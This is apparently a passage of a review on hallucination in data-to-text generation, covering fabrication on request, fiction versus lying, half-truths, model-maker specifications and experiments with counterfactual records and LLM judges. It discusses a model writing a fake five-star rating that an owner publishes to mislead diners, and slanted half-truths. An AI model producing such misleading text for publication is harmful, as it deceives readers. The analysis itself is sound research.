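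If the user had written "Let's pretend Freedonia is real and make up a capital", "Freedstadt" would have been a good answer. The right answer depends on whether the user is stipulating something or is mistaken about it, and the wording doesn't always make this clear. Someone who pastes in the Aromi record and asks for "a description of this Norwegian restaurant" may be writing a story or may have pasted the wrong record. In the second case, they would want to know about the mismatch.

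If the world isn't fixed in advance, evaluators could excuse any error by finding a world in which it is true. Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to specify the world, the view and the conflict policy when they define the evaluation. For a request to fabricate, the evaluator would work out from the user's words which facts the user has changed before looking at the answer.

A harder problem is that Liu and colleagues seem to combine two ideas of hallucination. Their formal definition depends only on whether claims are false in the chosen world. But they also describe hallucination as the result of a wrong picture of the world, and they exclude errors caused by training or prompting a model to sound confident when it "may know it is uncertain".

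If the evaluator keeps the record as the reference world, a model can hallucinate under the formal definition without having a wrong picture of the record. This happens when it reads "Italian" correctly but writes "Norwegian" on request. The formal definition is easier to apply because nobody has to find out how the model represents the restaurant, but the idea of a wrong picture is closer to what people usually mean when they complain about hallucinations.

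### What else is true in an invented world

Even when an instruction clearly overrides one fact, the evaluator has to decide whether the others still apply. A user who asks for a Norwegian Aromi hasn't mentioned its prices. The table above is based on the assumption that they stay low, which seems natural but needs a reason.

In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis discusses the similar question of how something can be true in a story without being stated there. The Sherlock Holmes stories place Holmes's home in Baker Street, which in real London is nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo. Lewis argues that Holmes therefore lives nearer to Paddington in the stories too, even though readers need a map to work this out.

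His explanation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It starts with the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. Roughly, a statement is true in the story if it holds in whichever of these worlds are most like the real one. London would have to be rearranged for Holmes to live nearer to Waterloo, and the stories give no reason for that. In a second version of the theory, Lewis compares these worlds with what the author's community generally believed instead of with the actual facts.

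The second version adapts well to data-to-text generation if the record replaces the community's beliefs. The evaluator makes the changes the user asked for and changes as little else as possible. Aromi becomes Norwegian but keeps its low prices, so calling it "expensive" is still a mistake. This holds even if the real Aromi has recently raised its prices, because neither the record nor the request includes that fact.

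The method also gives sensible answers about likely consequences. An Italian Aromi almost certainly serves pasta and a Norwegian one probably doesn't, so a description of the Norwegian one that kept the lasagna would be odd. It is much less clear whether the Norwegian Aromi still has Italian owners. Deciding which world differs least from the actual one takes judgment, and annotators who already disagree about entailment would surely disagree about this too.

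Some questions have no answer. Lewis thinks it is absurd to suppose there is a fact about the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, a detective in the Holmes stories. Similarly, the user's request does not determine how many tables the Norwegian Aromi has.

Lewis was explaining stories that already exist, but a model that has to invent something is in the author's position. Conan Doyle could have given Lestrade a blood type by writing it down, and a model can give the fictional Aromi five stars in the same way. Neither the record nor the instruction entails that rating, but the rating doesn't need their support. An invented rating can still contradict what the text has already established, for instance if Aromi has five stars in one paragraph and two in the next.

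Unsupported text is therefore not always a hallucination. In ordinary data-to-text generation it is, because the record alone determines what the text may state. But a user can also decide some of what the text may state, or let the model decide, and then a statement may go beyond the record without being a hallucination.

### Four kinds of request

Only some requests to fabricate call for text the source doesn't support, although another premise was that they all do. The table below compares four kinds of request, assuming that the real Aromi is a cheap Italian restaurant that nobody has rated, and that the empty rating field leaves open whether a rating exists.

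| What the user asks for | A compliant answer | Does the record support it? | Is it true of the real Aromi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful text from false data | "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant", from a record that the user has changed to "Norwegian" | Yes | No |
| A text that contradicts true data | "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant", from the original record | No, it contradicts it | No |
| An invented detail added to true data | "Aromi has a five-star rating." | No, it leaves this open | No |
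| A text that omits or slants the facts | "Aromi has no bad ratings on record." | Yes | Yes |

When the data are false, the user has already made up the facts and the model only has to put them into words, so the instruction doesn't conflict with the data. Nothing in the text is a hallucination by the definitions of Ji and colleagues. Thomson and Reiter's annotators would mark "Norwegian" as an error because they check whether the text is true. Researchers use false data to test whether models follow the record or fall back on what they learned in training, and in these tests they want the false statement that matches the record.

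A request to contradict true data conflicts with faithfulness. If a restaurant has only one cuisine, no text can both describe Aromi as Norwegian and agree with the original record. But the user has asked only for a text that departs from the record on one point, and the demand for complete agreement comes from whoever is evaluating the text. The record still provides the name, the type and the prices.

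The conflict is weaker when the user wants an invented detail. A text can express the whole record and then add a five-star rating without contradicting anything. It breaks only the rule against adding material, which applies to ordinary data-to-text generation but not to this request. The rating could even be true, if a customer had given Aromi five stars without the user's knowledge. If the user doesn't specify what to invent, they may reject the model's choice, but that doesn't make it a factual mistake.

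Omission and slant differ from the other cases because the text need not contain anything false or unsupported. "Aromi has no bad ratings on record" is strictly accurate, since the record contains no ratings. It would pass Dušek and Kasner's hallucination check, at least on a literal reading. But readers of a restaurant guide will probably conclude that customers like Aromi. Kasner and colleagues could mark the sentence as "misleading".

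Many requests of this kind are harmless. For example, a user may want a description without the price because the price appears elsewhere on the page.

The original argument therefore applies only to contradictions and invented details. A text that faithfully reports false data isn't a hallucination, and a slanted text can do more damage than an invented one without being a hallucination.

### Fabricating, lying and making mistakes

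The remaining premise is that a good answer gives the user what they asked for. One objection is that a model shouldn't lie for its user, just as an honest employee shouldn't lie for an employer. Whether this objection applies depends on whether fabricating on request is lying.

John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) distinguishes fiction from lying. Someone who makes an assertion is committed to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it and is supposed to believe it. A novelist writes the same kinds of sentences without these commitments. According to Searle, the novelist pretends to make assertions, under conventions that suspend the usual rules, and does not intend to deceive.

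The pretense doesn't excuse every error. If Conan Doyle had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route, Searle would call it a blunder, because the stories refer to the real London, even though inventing Dr. Watson was not a blunder. The "expensive Norwegian restaurant" similarly mixes real reference with invention.

Belief, intention and audience together separate the main cases:

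| | What the writer believes | What the writer is trying to do | What the reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The statement is true, or the writer is guessing | Give accurate information | Accurate information |
| Lie | The statement is false | Make the reader believe it | Accurate information |
| Fabrication on request | The statement is false or invented | Give the user the text they asked for | An invention, if the reader is the user |

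People disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions in the way humans do. An evaluator can use rough substitutes, such as whether the model correctly answers a direct question about what food Aromi serves. If it answers "Italian" and writes "Norwegian" only when a user asks for a Norwegian restaurant, it probably hasn't misread the record.

The audience matters most in practice. A restaurant owner who asks a model to make up a five-star rating knows that it is fake, so the model hasn't deceived the owner. If the owner publishes the rating in a guide, the same sentence will mislead readers, and the owner will be lying with text the model wrote. Comparing the text with the record can't distinguish this case from a short story about a successful restaurant.

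Slanted texts need a finer vocabulary, because they can mislead without a false statement. Van Deemter borrows two definitions from Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, who studied lying in formal logic:

- **Withholding information:** something is true and the speaker does not communicate it, although the hearer believes that the speaker would communicate it if it were true.
- **Half-truth:** the speaker communicates something true, from which the hearer believes that something false follows.

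The forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane withholds information. A man who boasts of his permanent position at a company but leaves out that the company is almost bankrupt tells a half-truth. "Aromi has no bad ratings on record" is also a half-truth if readers infer that customers have rated it well.

Neither definition, as van Deemter formulates it, mentions the speaker's intentions. This makes both convenient for evaluating language models, since an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a model meant to mislead anyone. But the definitions also cover honest oversights, so a text can meet them without being deceptive. Both also depend on what the hearer believes. The same sentence is a half-truth for the guide's readers but not for the owner, who knows that nobody has rated the restaurant. Van Deemter suggests that annotators could try to apply such categories to essays but expects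 them to disagree substantially.

### What model makers ask for

Companies that build language models have to decide when their models may write falsehoods. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explains that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for playing devil's advocate or another character. He treats these as exceptions to a strict personal code against lying, along with games such as Diplomacy, in which the players have agreed that statements may be false.

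This is close to Searle's view of fiction. A user who asks for an imaginary Norwegian Aromi knows that the description isn't meant as fact, but a stranger who later reads it in a restaurant guide doesn't. The model therefore hasn't lied to the user, though that doesn't settle whether it should have helped.

The constitution states Anthropic's aims and isn't a record of what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document.

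OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support people's agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's own knowledge, actions and doubts.

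On that description, the value concerns the model's knowledge and conduct more than the truth of every sentence it writes. A model would clearly violate it by making up a rating and telling the user it came from the record, but an invented rating doesn't obviously violate it if the user knows the rating is invented.

In data-to-text research, a faithful model follows the record, so it describes Aromi as Italian. Here, "faithfulness" can also mean following the user's intent, and a model that is faithful in this sense will describe Aromi as Norwegian if the user really wants that.

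Among the remaining values, harm minimization and care are the main ones that concern other people's interests. Harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both seem to count against writing the owner's fake rating, since its whole purpose is to mislead diners, but not against writing a flawed match report for a teacher.

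These values often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a glowing description of Aromi would be a better test, because the user might be writing a novel or an advertisement.

Under the Spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and ask for clarification when necessary. That is good advice for unclear requests, such as the one from the user who pasted in an Italian restaurant's record and asked about a Norwegian one.

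The developer of an application may also have given the model instructions. Under the Spec, developers direct an application within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the developer's constraints. If a restaurant guide's developer has told the model to stick to the record, the model should decline to change the food when a user asks for a Norwegian Aromi, though declining would be unhelpful in a general writing assistant.

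So a good answer doesn't always give the user what they asked for, but this objection resolves only some of the puzzling cases. It doesn't resolve the teacher's request, which is harmless and which no developer has forbidden, because a report without mistakes would be useless.

### A true answer to a request for a falsehood

Suppose a user gives a model the original Aromi record and asks for one false sentence about the restaurant. The model writes:

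> Aromi is an Italian restaurant.

The sentence is faithful to the record and true of the world, but the model has not done what it was asked to do. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, the sentence contains no hallucination. Xu and colleagues would presumably classify it as a task requirement inconsistency, and therefore as a faithfulness hallucination.

For Liu and colleagues, the diagnosis should depend on how the model went wrong. If it read the record correctly but overlooked the word "false", it made an instruction-following error. But it may have misread the food as Norwegian and then written "Italian" in an attempt to say something false. In that case its error was in reading the record, and following the instruction led it to write a true sentence. The two models would produce identical text, so an evaluator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as their answers to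 a direct question about the food.

The request can also be ambiguous. If Aromi has become expensive since someone filled in the record, "Aromi is an expensive restaurant" contradicts the record but is true. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the user wanted a sentence that contradicts the record or one that is false about the real restaurant.

The request changes what the answer conveys, because a person who asks for a falsehood will assume the reply is false. The user would have correctly concluded from "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant" that Aromi isn't Norwegian. The model's actual sentence agrees with the record, so an annotator who compares only those two will find no error, but a user who trusts the model will conclude that Aromi doesn't serve Italian food.

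## What models do when the data are false or invented

When a user supplies false or invented data and wants an ordinary description of it, the model only has to follow the data. But it may have learned something different about the subject in training and write that instead.

Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving models deliberately false data. Models seem to handle such data slightly worse than true data, but in the largest and most recent test the difference was so small that it may come from the judge rather than the models.

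### How researchers make false data

Axelsson and Skantze proposed the method that later studies have followed. It starts from true triples, keeps the properties and swaps the subjects and values, which gives three versions of the same data. These examples come from the GEM 2024 shared task, a competition for data-to-text systems:

| Version | Triple | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Barack Obama, birth year, 1961 | Nothing |
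| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961 | Another real person takes Obama's place |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397 | A language model has made up the name and the year |

For the second triple, the faithful sentence is "Lady Gaga was born in 1961". If a model gives her real birth year, 1986, the sentence is true but is an intrinsic hallucination by Ji and colleagues' definition.

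To make counterfactual data, a program replaces each item with a random one of the same type, such as a person with another person or a date with another date. This easily produces impossible combinations. Axelsson and Skantze sorted the dates to reduce the number of people whose deaths came before their births, but the sorting didn't affect dates that were part of names, so someone born in 1975 still took part in a sporting event of 1970. They also had to remake an early version of their data because some of the random statements could be read as Holocaust denial. For the fictional data, they asked GPT-3 for made-up names "for a short story I'm writing".

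Testing models on both fictional and counterfactual data helps to identify the cause of their mistakes. A model has no stored facts about the fictional Wonyer Lator, so its memory can neither help nor interfere, but its memory of Lady Gaga can interfere when the data about her are false. If models do worse on counterfactual data than on fictional data, interference is a likely cause. If they do equally badly on both, they may simply be missing the help that familiar facts provide.

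This comparison is imperfect because many counterfactual records are nonsense. In one example from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic is named "the main railway station ...". Anyone would struggle to write a natural sentence about this, whatever they knew about Czech parks. A user who falsifies a record will usually make a more sensible change, such as replacing one cuisine with another.

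### Why a model might ignore the data

Researchers call a clash between the input and what a model has learned a context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines it by splitting the prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*. The model's parametric knowledge, meaning the knowledge stored in its parameters, is the answer it gives to *q* alone:

*y*<sub>PK</sub> = M(*q*)

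A conflict occurs when the prompt contains a context *c′* that contradicts the answer the model gives without that context. For example, if a model answers "1986" when asked for Lady Gaga's birth year, a record that gives 1961 creates a conflict.

On this definition, whether a record creates a conflict depends on what the model has learned as well as on the record. A true record can create a conflict if the model learned something false. A false record about an obscure singer creates none in a model that never learned the truth, so counterfactual data may not produce the conflict that researchers want to study.

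A survey by Rongwu Xu and others, summarized in *MillStone* (2025), separates this context-memory conflict from two related ones, in which documents in the prompt disagree with each other or a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. Research on context-memory conflict has mostly used question answering. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), some studies found that models rely too much on memory, while others found that they generally follow the documents in the prompt. In one study, models readily accepted a coherent text that contradicted their memory if it was the only evidence, but favored their memory if the prompt also contained evidence for it.

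Data-to-text generation is usually closer to the easier of these two cases, because the record is the only evidence in the prompt, with nothing to support the model's own version. This is a reason to expect a fairly small effect.

### An early experiment with ChatGPT

Axelsson and Skantze took 70 sets of seven connected triples from the public database Wikidata, each set about a person. They made all three versions of each set and had gpt-3.5-turbo write a text for each, 210 in total. The model was told to turn one triple into a sentence and then insert the other six, keeping the result as short as possible and adding nothing. It also had to fit everything into one sentence without semicolons, which may have encouraged omissions.

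The researchers then checked whether each text stated, omitted or contradicted each of its seven triples. They also recorded whether the text added anything that the triples didn't support:

| Data | Triples stated | Triples omitted | Triples contradicted | Texts with unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

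The factual texts contain the most contradictions. If stored knowledge simply overrode false data, the counterfactual texts should contain the most. The model omitted invented data more often than true data, and the total number of faulty triples hardly changes (19, 20 and 22).

The distribution of the three outcomes differed significantly between the versions (p = 0.033), but in follow-up tests only the factual and fictional data differed significantly. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that counterfactual data affected what the model stated, omitted or contradicted. The tests also treated all 1,470 triples as independent, although each text contained seven, so even the significant results are probably weaker than they look.

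The rates of unsupported additions did not differ significantly either (p = 0.80). In texts about real people, the model identified Raghad Hussein's mother and named Emperor Shun as someone's predecessor. Neither fact was in the triples, and the model had presumably learned both in training. In the counterfactual texts, it wrote that a gallery held someone's paintings "despite" the painter being a pharaoh. The data supported both facts, but the model added the suggestion that they were at odds. Other additions had little to do with what the model knew. In all three versions, it wrote that people were "survived by" relatives when the triples didn't show who died first.

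Axelsson and Skantze's counts exclude unexpected tenses, because the prompt didn't give the current date. They also exclude guessed pronouns, such as "she" for a fictional character whose name could belong to a man or a woman. Both choices are reasonable, but counting guessed genders as unsupported information might have raised the number of texts with additions for fictional data above nine.

Axelsson and Skantze first asked three crowdworkers to check the triples in each text. The crowdworkers' agreement was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.016), so Axelsson and Skantze discarded these judgments and annotated the triples themselves. They also annotated the additions themselves, after pilot tests showed low agreement. The conditions differed by a few triples, so another careful reader could have reached somewhat different results.

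The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT was unusually likely to add information, partly by comparing its rate with the rates of "addition" that Yin and Wan reported. That comparison is doubtful because Yin and Wan use "addition" to mean unnecessary details that are in the data.

This small study of a model from 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. Its most lasting contribution was its method, which the organizers of GEM 2024 applied to a wider range of systems.

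### The GEM 2024 shared task

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes six test sets. The organizers made factual, counterfactual and fictional versions of two collections, the existing WebNLG test data and new data about people from Wikidata. They provided no training data, but participants could use older collections. For the human evaluation, the organizers sampled 180 inputs from each test set, each with two to seven triples.

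The results of that evaluation appeared a year later in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025). At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including "No-Additions", the criterion that the text contains only information from the input. The raters had to pass a training task, and they agreed with each other far more than Axelsson and Skantze's crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for No-Additions in English).

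The table below gives the average No-Additions scores of the six systems that wrote English texts for all six test sets:

| System | How it works | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Language models prompted with similar examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | A trained language model, then a second one to merge sentences | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | A trained language model | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
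| RDFpyrealb | Hand-written rules | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | A trained language model | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Hand-written rules, then a language model to rephrase | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

All five systems with a language model scored lower on counterfactual data than on factual data, by between 0.28 and 0.57 points. Sedoc and colleagues call the overall decline "rather moderate". The purely rule-based system lost only 0.08 points, as one would expect, because its rules work the same way whether or not the data are true.

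RDFpyrealb also helps rule out the possibility that raters may have marked texts down because the facts in them were strange. Its texts contained the same strange facts, but its scores hardly changed. DCU-NLG-Small also begins with hand-written rules, but a language model then rephrases the result, and its score fell the most. With one system of each kind, this is only suggestive, but it points to the language models as the source of the decline.

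Some of the decline on No-Additions may be a reaction to clumsy sentences rather than to added content. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that people's ratings of accuracy partly reflect how well a text reads, and most of the systems wrote less grammatically about counterfactual data. DCU-NLG-PBN's grammar score, for instance, fell from 6.06 to 5.67.

It is also unclear whether conflict with stored knowledge caused the lower scores. In English, DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing got their lowest scores on fictional data, which should not conflict with anything the models have stored. The Spanish results fit the conflict explanation better. All three systems evaluated in Spanish scored lowest on counterfactual data, and OSU CompLing scored slightly higher on fictional data (5.84) than on factual data (5.78). OSU CompLing's developers had trained it on examples of all three types, but this evidently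 didn't prevent the decline in English.

SaarLST had the highest average on every criterion. For each input, the system retrieves earlier examples with similar properties, so a model asked about a birth year sees how other texts expressed one. Jobanputra and Demberg, who built the system, suggest in *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task* that these examples helped the models follow the input instead of knowledge that conflicted with it. The examples may well help, but the scores for additions are weak evidence for this, because SaarLST lost 0.55 points on counterfactual data, almost the largest decline of the six, and DipInfo-UniTo overtook it.

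Jobanputra and Demberg also point to a "reliability gap", because even the best system fell well short of 7. But an average of 5.9 can't be converted into an error rate. On the factual WebNLG data, the raters gave human-written texts only 5.05 for No-Additions, lower than most of the systems' scores.

### A larger test with newer models

Kochelka and colleagues tested nine openly available models with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters. They built their triples from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge, such as regional history and popular music, and made counterfactual and fictional versions by swapping items as before. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers in Germany.

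Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, scored every text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The comparison below uses the 912 inputs that exist in all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Overall, counterfactual data lowered the average score by 0.049 points and fictional data lowered it by 0.030. Both differences are statistically significant because there were so many texts, but they are tiny. The average score fell from 4.87 in English to 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, almost 30 times the drop for counterfactual data. Kimi also deducted points for omissions and for writing in the wrong language, so the score doesn't measure hallucination alone.

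A small average can hide striking failures. One counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote "1620", despite instructions to use only the triples and preserve every date. That year wasn't in the input, so it almost certainly came from the model's stored knowledge. Thomson and Reiter's annotators would have accepted it because it is true. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet.

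The small average is weak evidence that models can resist their own knowledge, because much of the data probably didn't conflict with anything they knew. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts partly because models are less likely to know them, and a model that doesn't know when a battle took place has no knowledge that conflicts with a false date. The researchers checked this by asking each model to classify the triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, and the small models were right 33% to 36% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

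They therefore also grouped the scores by how the model itself had classified the data. If disbelief causes mistakes, a model should do worse on data it considers counterfactual, whether or not that classification is right. On true data, the nine models averaged 4.47 when they classified the data as factual and 4.34 when they classified them as counterfactual. That gap is larger than the effect of falsifying the data, but it doesn't establish that disbelief caused it. Long or awkward inputs may be both harder to write up and more likely to look false. The pattern also didn't hold for the medium-sized models, which as a group did slightly better on data they considered counterfactual.

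Kochelka and colleagues report about twice as many hallucinations for fictional and counterfactual data as for factual data in medium and small models, but their error table also groups texts by the class the model *predicted*, not the true class. For small models, Kimi found hallucinations in 12.8% of texts in the "fictional" group and 3.6% in the "factual" group. One small model, Tiny Aya, classified 78% of all its inputs as fictional, while the other two rarely did. Its texts make up about four-fifths of the "fictional" group, so the high rate may be due more to Tiny Aya than to invented data. In the large models, which classified the data more accurately, the hallucination rate was between 0.6% and 0.7% for all three groups.

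### When the judge creates the effect

Kochelka and colleagues also had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, score the same texts. Its scores were 0.177 points lower for counterfactual data, compared with 0.049 points lower from the first judge. It also found far more hallucinations in the large models' texts than the first judge did, at 10.7% for data that the models considered counterfactual and 3.2% for data they considered factual. A researcher who used only this judge could have concluded that the models struggled with false data.

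Kimi's result suited the researchers, but they had also checked its scores against their own. They scored 540 texts themselves and used the scores to adjust the judges' instructions, then scored 108 new texts to test the judges. On the new texts, Kimi's agreement with the researchers was 0.711 on a weighted kappa (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek, even though they had developed the instructions with DeepSeek. They thank the paper's anonymous reviewers for encouraging them to use a better judge. Claude Opus 5 agreed with them even more closely than Kimi, but was too expensive to use on more than 100,000 texts.

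On the first 540 texts, DeepSeek had looked tolerable, with 81% of its scores within one point of the human ones. That figure doesn't show whether its mistakes were spread evenly across true and false data. A judge that is slightly too harsh on every text can still compare the two fairly, but one that is harsh only on counterfactual texts will create a difference that looks like a fault in the models that wrote them.

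Kimi has this problem too. On the texts that people also scored, it gave higher scores than they did, by 0.35 points for factual data but only 0.16 for counterfactual data. This bias of 0.19 points is about four times the penalty Kimi was supposed to measure, so the study can't show with any confidence that the penalty is real. Subtracting the bias would turn the penalty into a small advantage for counterfactual data, but that correction is too simple because the researchers deliberately included many difficult texts in the sample.

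Telling the judges which data were false didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek became more lenient, by 0.148 points on average and by 0.25 for counterfactual data, but agreed less with people. Kimi's scores hardly changed.

Models used as judges can face the same conflict between a supplied text and their own knowledge as the models they assess. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the correct answer according to the passage was yes. A model answered by repeating the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked this as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. It relied on its own knowledge of dentistry when its task was to compare the answer with the reference answer.

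GEM 2024 shows that LLM judges can also understate the effect of false data. Four language models scored the same texts as the human raters, but their average scores fell much less on counterfactual data. SaarLST's No-Additions score, for example, went from 6.86 to 6.66 with these judges and from 5.88 to 5.33 with people. The judges often gave full marks, which left little room for a difference to show. Researchers therefore need human scores for each kind of data to tell whether an LLM judge is exaggerating the effect of false data or nearly hiding it.

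### What the model has to do with the data

Kochelka and colleagues tried to address any remaining conflict with a clearer instruction, but it didn't help. The new prompt warned the models that some inputs contradicted common knowledge and told them to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct it, hedge, refuse or add a disclaimer. The average score for all the data worsened by only 0.012 points. Almost half of the texts were identical to the earlier ones, and the penalty for counterfactual data didn't shrink.

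The original prompt already forbade the models to add, omit or infer anything, which makes this result less surprising. The effect also varied between models. Llama 4 Scout, which had corrected the date of the battle, lost 0.188 points with the new prompt, while the small Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.121. The largest changes in individual scores came from the formatting of texts in Upper Sorbian and had nothing to do with belief.

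The task itself seems to matter more than the wording of the instruction. Sun and colleagues first asked six models each question in several ways and kept only consistent answers. This established that the models already had an answer of their own, which avoids the difficulty with Kochelka's local facts. They then gave the models passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

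Contradictions made little difference when models had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, and some models did slightly better with the absurd passages. But when models had to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted the model's own answer. The largest gap was about 31 percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the test. Stronger instructions changed the models' overall scores but not this pattern.

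Models could also rely too much on the text. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. The model also made the opposite error, sometimes relying on memory when it should have used the passage.

These results help explain why the penalty is small in data-to-text generation while the effects in question answering are larger. Turning "Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961" into a sentence is close to copying, because the triple contains the year and the model only has to build a sentence around it. Since the same facts appeared in both the copying and the question-answering tasks, the difference in results can't be due to the models' prior knowledge. The multiple-choice format may have contributed, though,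 if the options included the model's own answer.

If this explanation is right, false data should cause more trouble when a model has to interpret them. A model writing a forecast from hundreds of altered readings, or a report on an altered financial table, has much more opportunity to fall back on what usually happens. These studies didn't test such inputs. The longest record in Kochelka's data had nine triples, and the longest in GEM 2024 had seven.

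The researchers never asked a model to deceive anyone in these experiments. Even in the prompt that warned about contradictory data, they asked for an accurate copy of what the triples contain. A model that writes that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013 has therefore done the same job as a template with a gap for the year. It took the false date from its input, and the researchers who read the sentence knew this. The same model might behave quite differently if a user gave it the correct date, 1620, and asked it to make up a wrong one.

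## Telling a model to supply the falsehood itself

A writer who has to make up a falsehood has a harder task than one who is given false data. To misstate Aromi's cuisine, for example, the writer has to pick another cuisine, make sure it conflicts with the record and leave the other facts alone. Researchers often make requests like this because they need false sentences to test fact-checking programs. They asked people to write these sentences before language models could do it well.

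### Asking people for false sentences

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 118,275 true and false statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Crowdworkers first wrote true statements, some simple and others requiring counting, comparing or similar reasoning. Workers then rewrote true statements as false ones. One table about a US election supports the statement that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton were both re-elected. The false version replaces Burton with George Paul Miller, who had lost his party's renomination.

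The workers had to keep the original style and length, and they couldn't just add "not" or "never". Otherwise, a program could learn that sentences with "not" are usually false and ignore the table. True and false statements ended up with the same average length, 13.8 words.

In a later check, workers earned 5 cents per statement for deciding whether to reject it, for instance because it was ambiguous, had a typo or was neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted by the table. They rejected about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones. This suggests that good false statements are harder to write than good true ones, although the figures don't show how many of the rejected false statements were not actually false.

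TabFact has no statements that the table neither supports nor refutes. Chen and colleagues dropped this category because workers often disagreed about it and confused it with false statements. The two categories correspond roughly to extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination.

Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *INFOTABS*, kept the third category. They showed workers an info-box, the summary table in a Wikipedia article, and asked for one true sentence, one false sentence and one that might or might not be true. The result was 23,738 sentences about 2,540 info-boxes. These examples are about the rock band Jefferson Starship:

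| Request | What the worker wrote | What the table contains |
|---|---|---|
| True | The band started on the West Coast of the United States | It comes from San Francisco |
| False | The band has performed continuously | It was inactive between 1984 and 1992 |
| May or may not be true | The band won many awards for its music | Nothing about awards |

The instructions discouraged trivial changes, such as adding "not" or altering a number. They also told workers to avoid information from outside the table, including names of people and places. This rule is slightly odd for the third sentence, which has to go beyond the table. The sentence about awards does so by adding a claim without naming an award.

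To check the sentences, the researchers had five workers label each one in the development and test sets. The majority label differed from what the writer had intended for 16% to 21% of the sentences, depending on the set. Some of these differences were presumably the workers' mistakes, and the figures cover all three kinds of sentence. Still, they show that when a writer tries to contradict a table or leave a question open, readers won't always judge that the sentence does so.

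The writers also left clues in their wording. A model given only the sentences, without the tables, chose the right label about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. In another test set, experts turned true sentences false and false ones true by changing as few words as possible, such as "in the 21st century" to "before the 21st century". Accuracy without the tables fell to about 50% on this set, still well above chance.

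### A setting for hallucination

Early neural systems for data-to-text generation couldn't follow a written request to get something wrong, but *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) gave one a setting for how far its text should stray from the data. The training data, WikiBio, paired tables about people with biographical sentences, and an earlier study had found that 62% of the sentences contained information that wasn't in the tables. Filippova kept the pairs and labeled each one with an estimate of how far the sentence strayed from its table, so that the model could learn what the labels meant.

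The simpler estimate is the share of words in the text that don't appear in the data:

hal(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |*W<sub>y</sub>* ∩ *W<sub>x</sub>*| / |*W<sub>y</sub>*|

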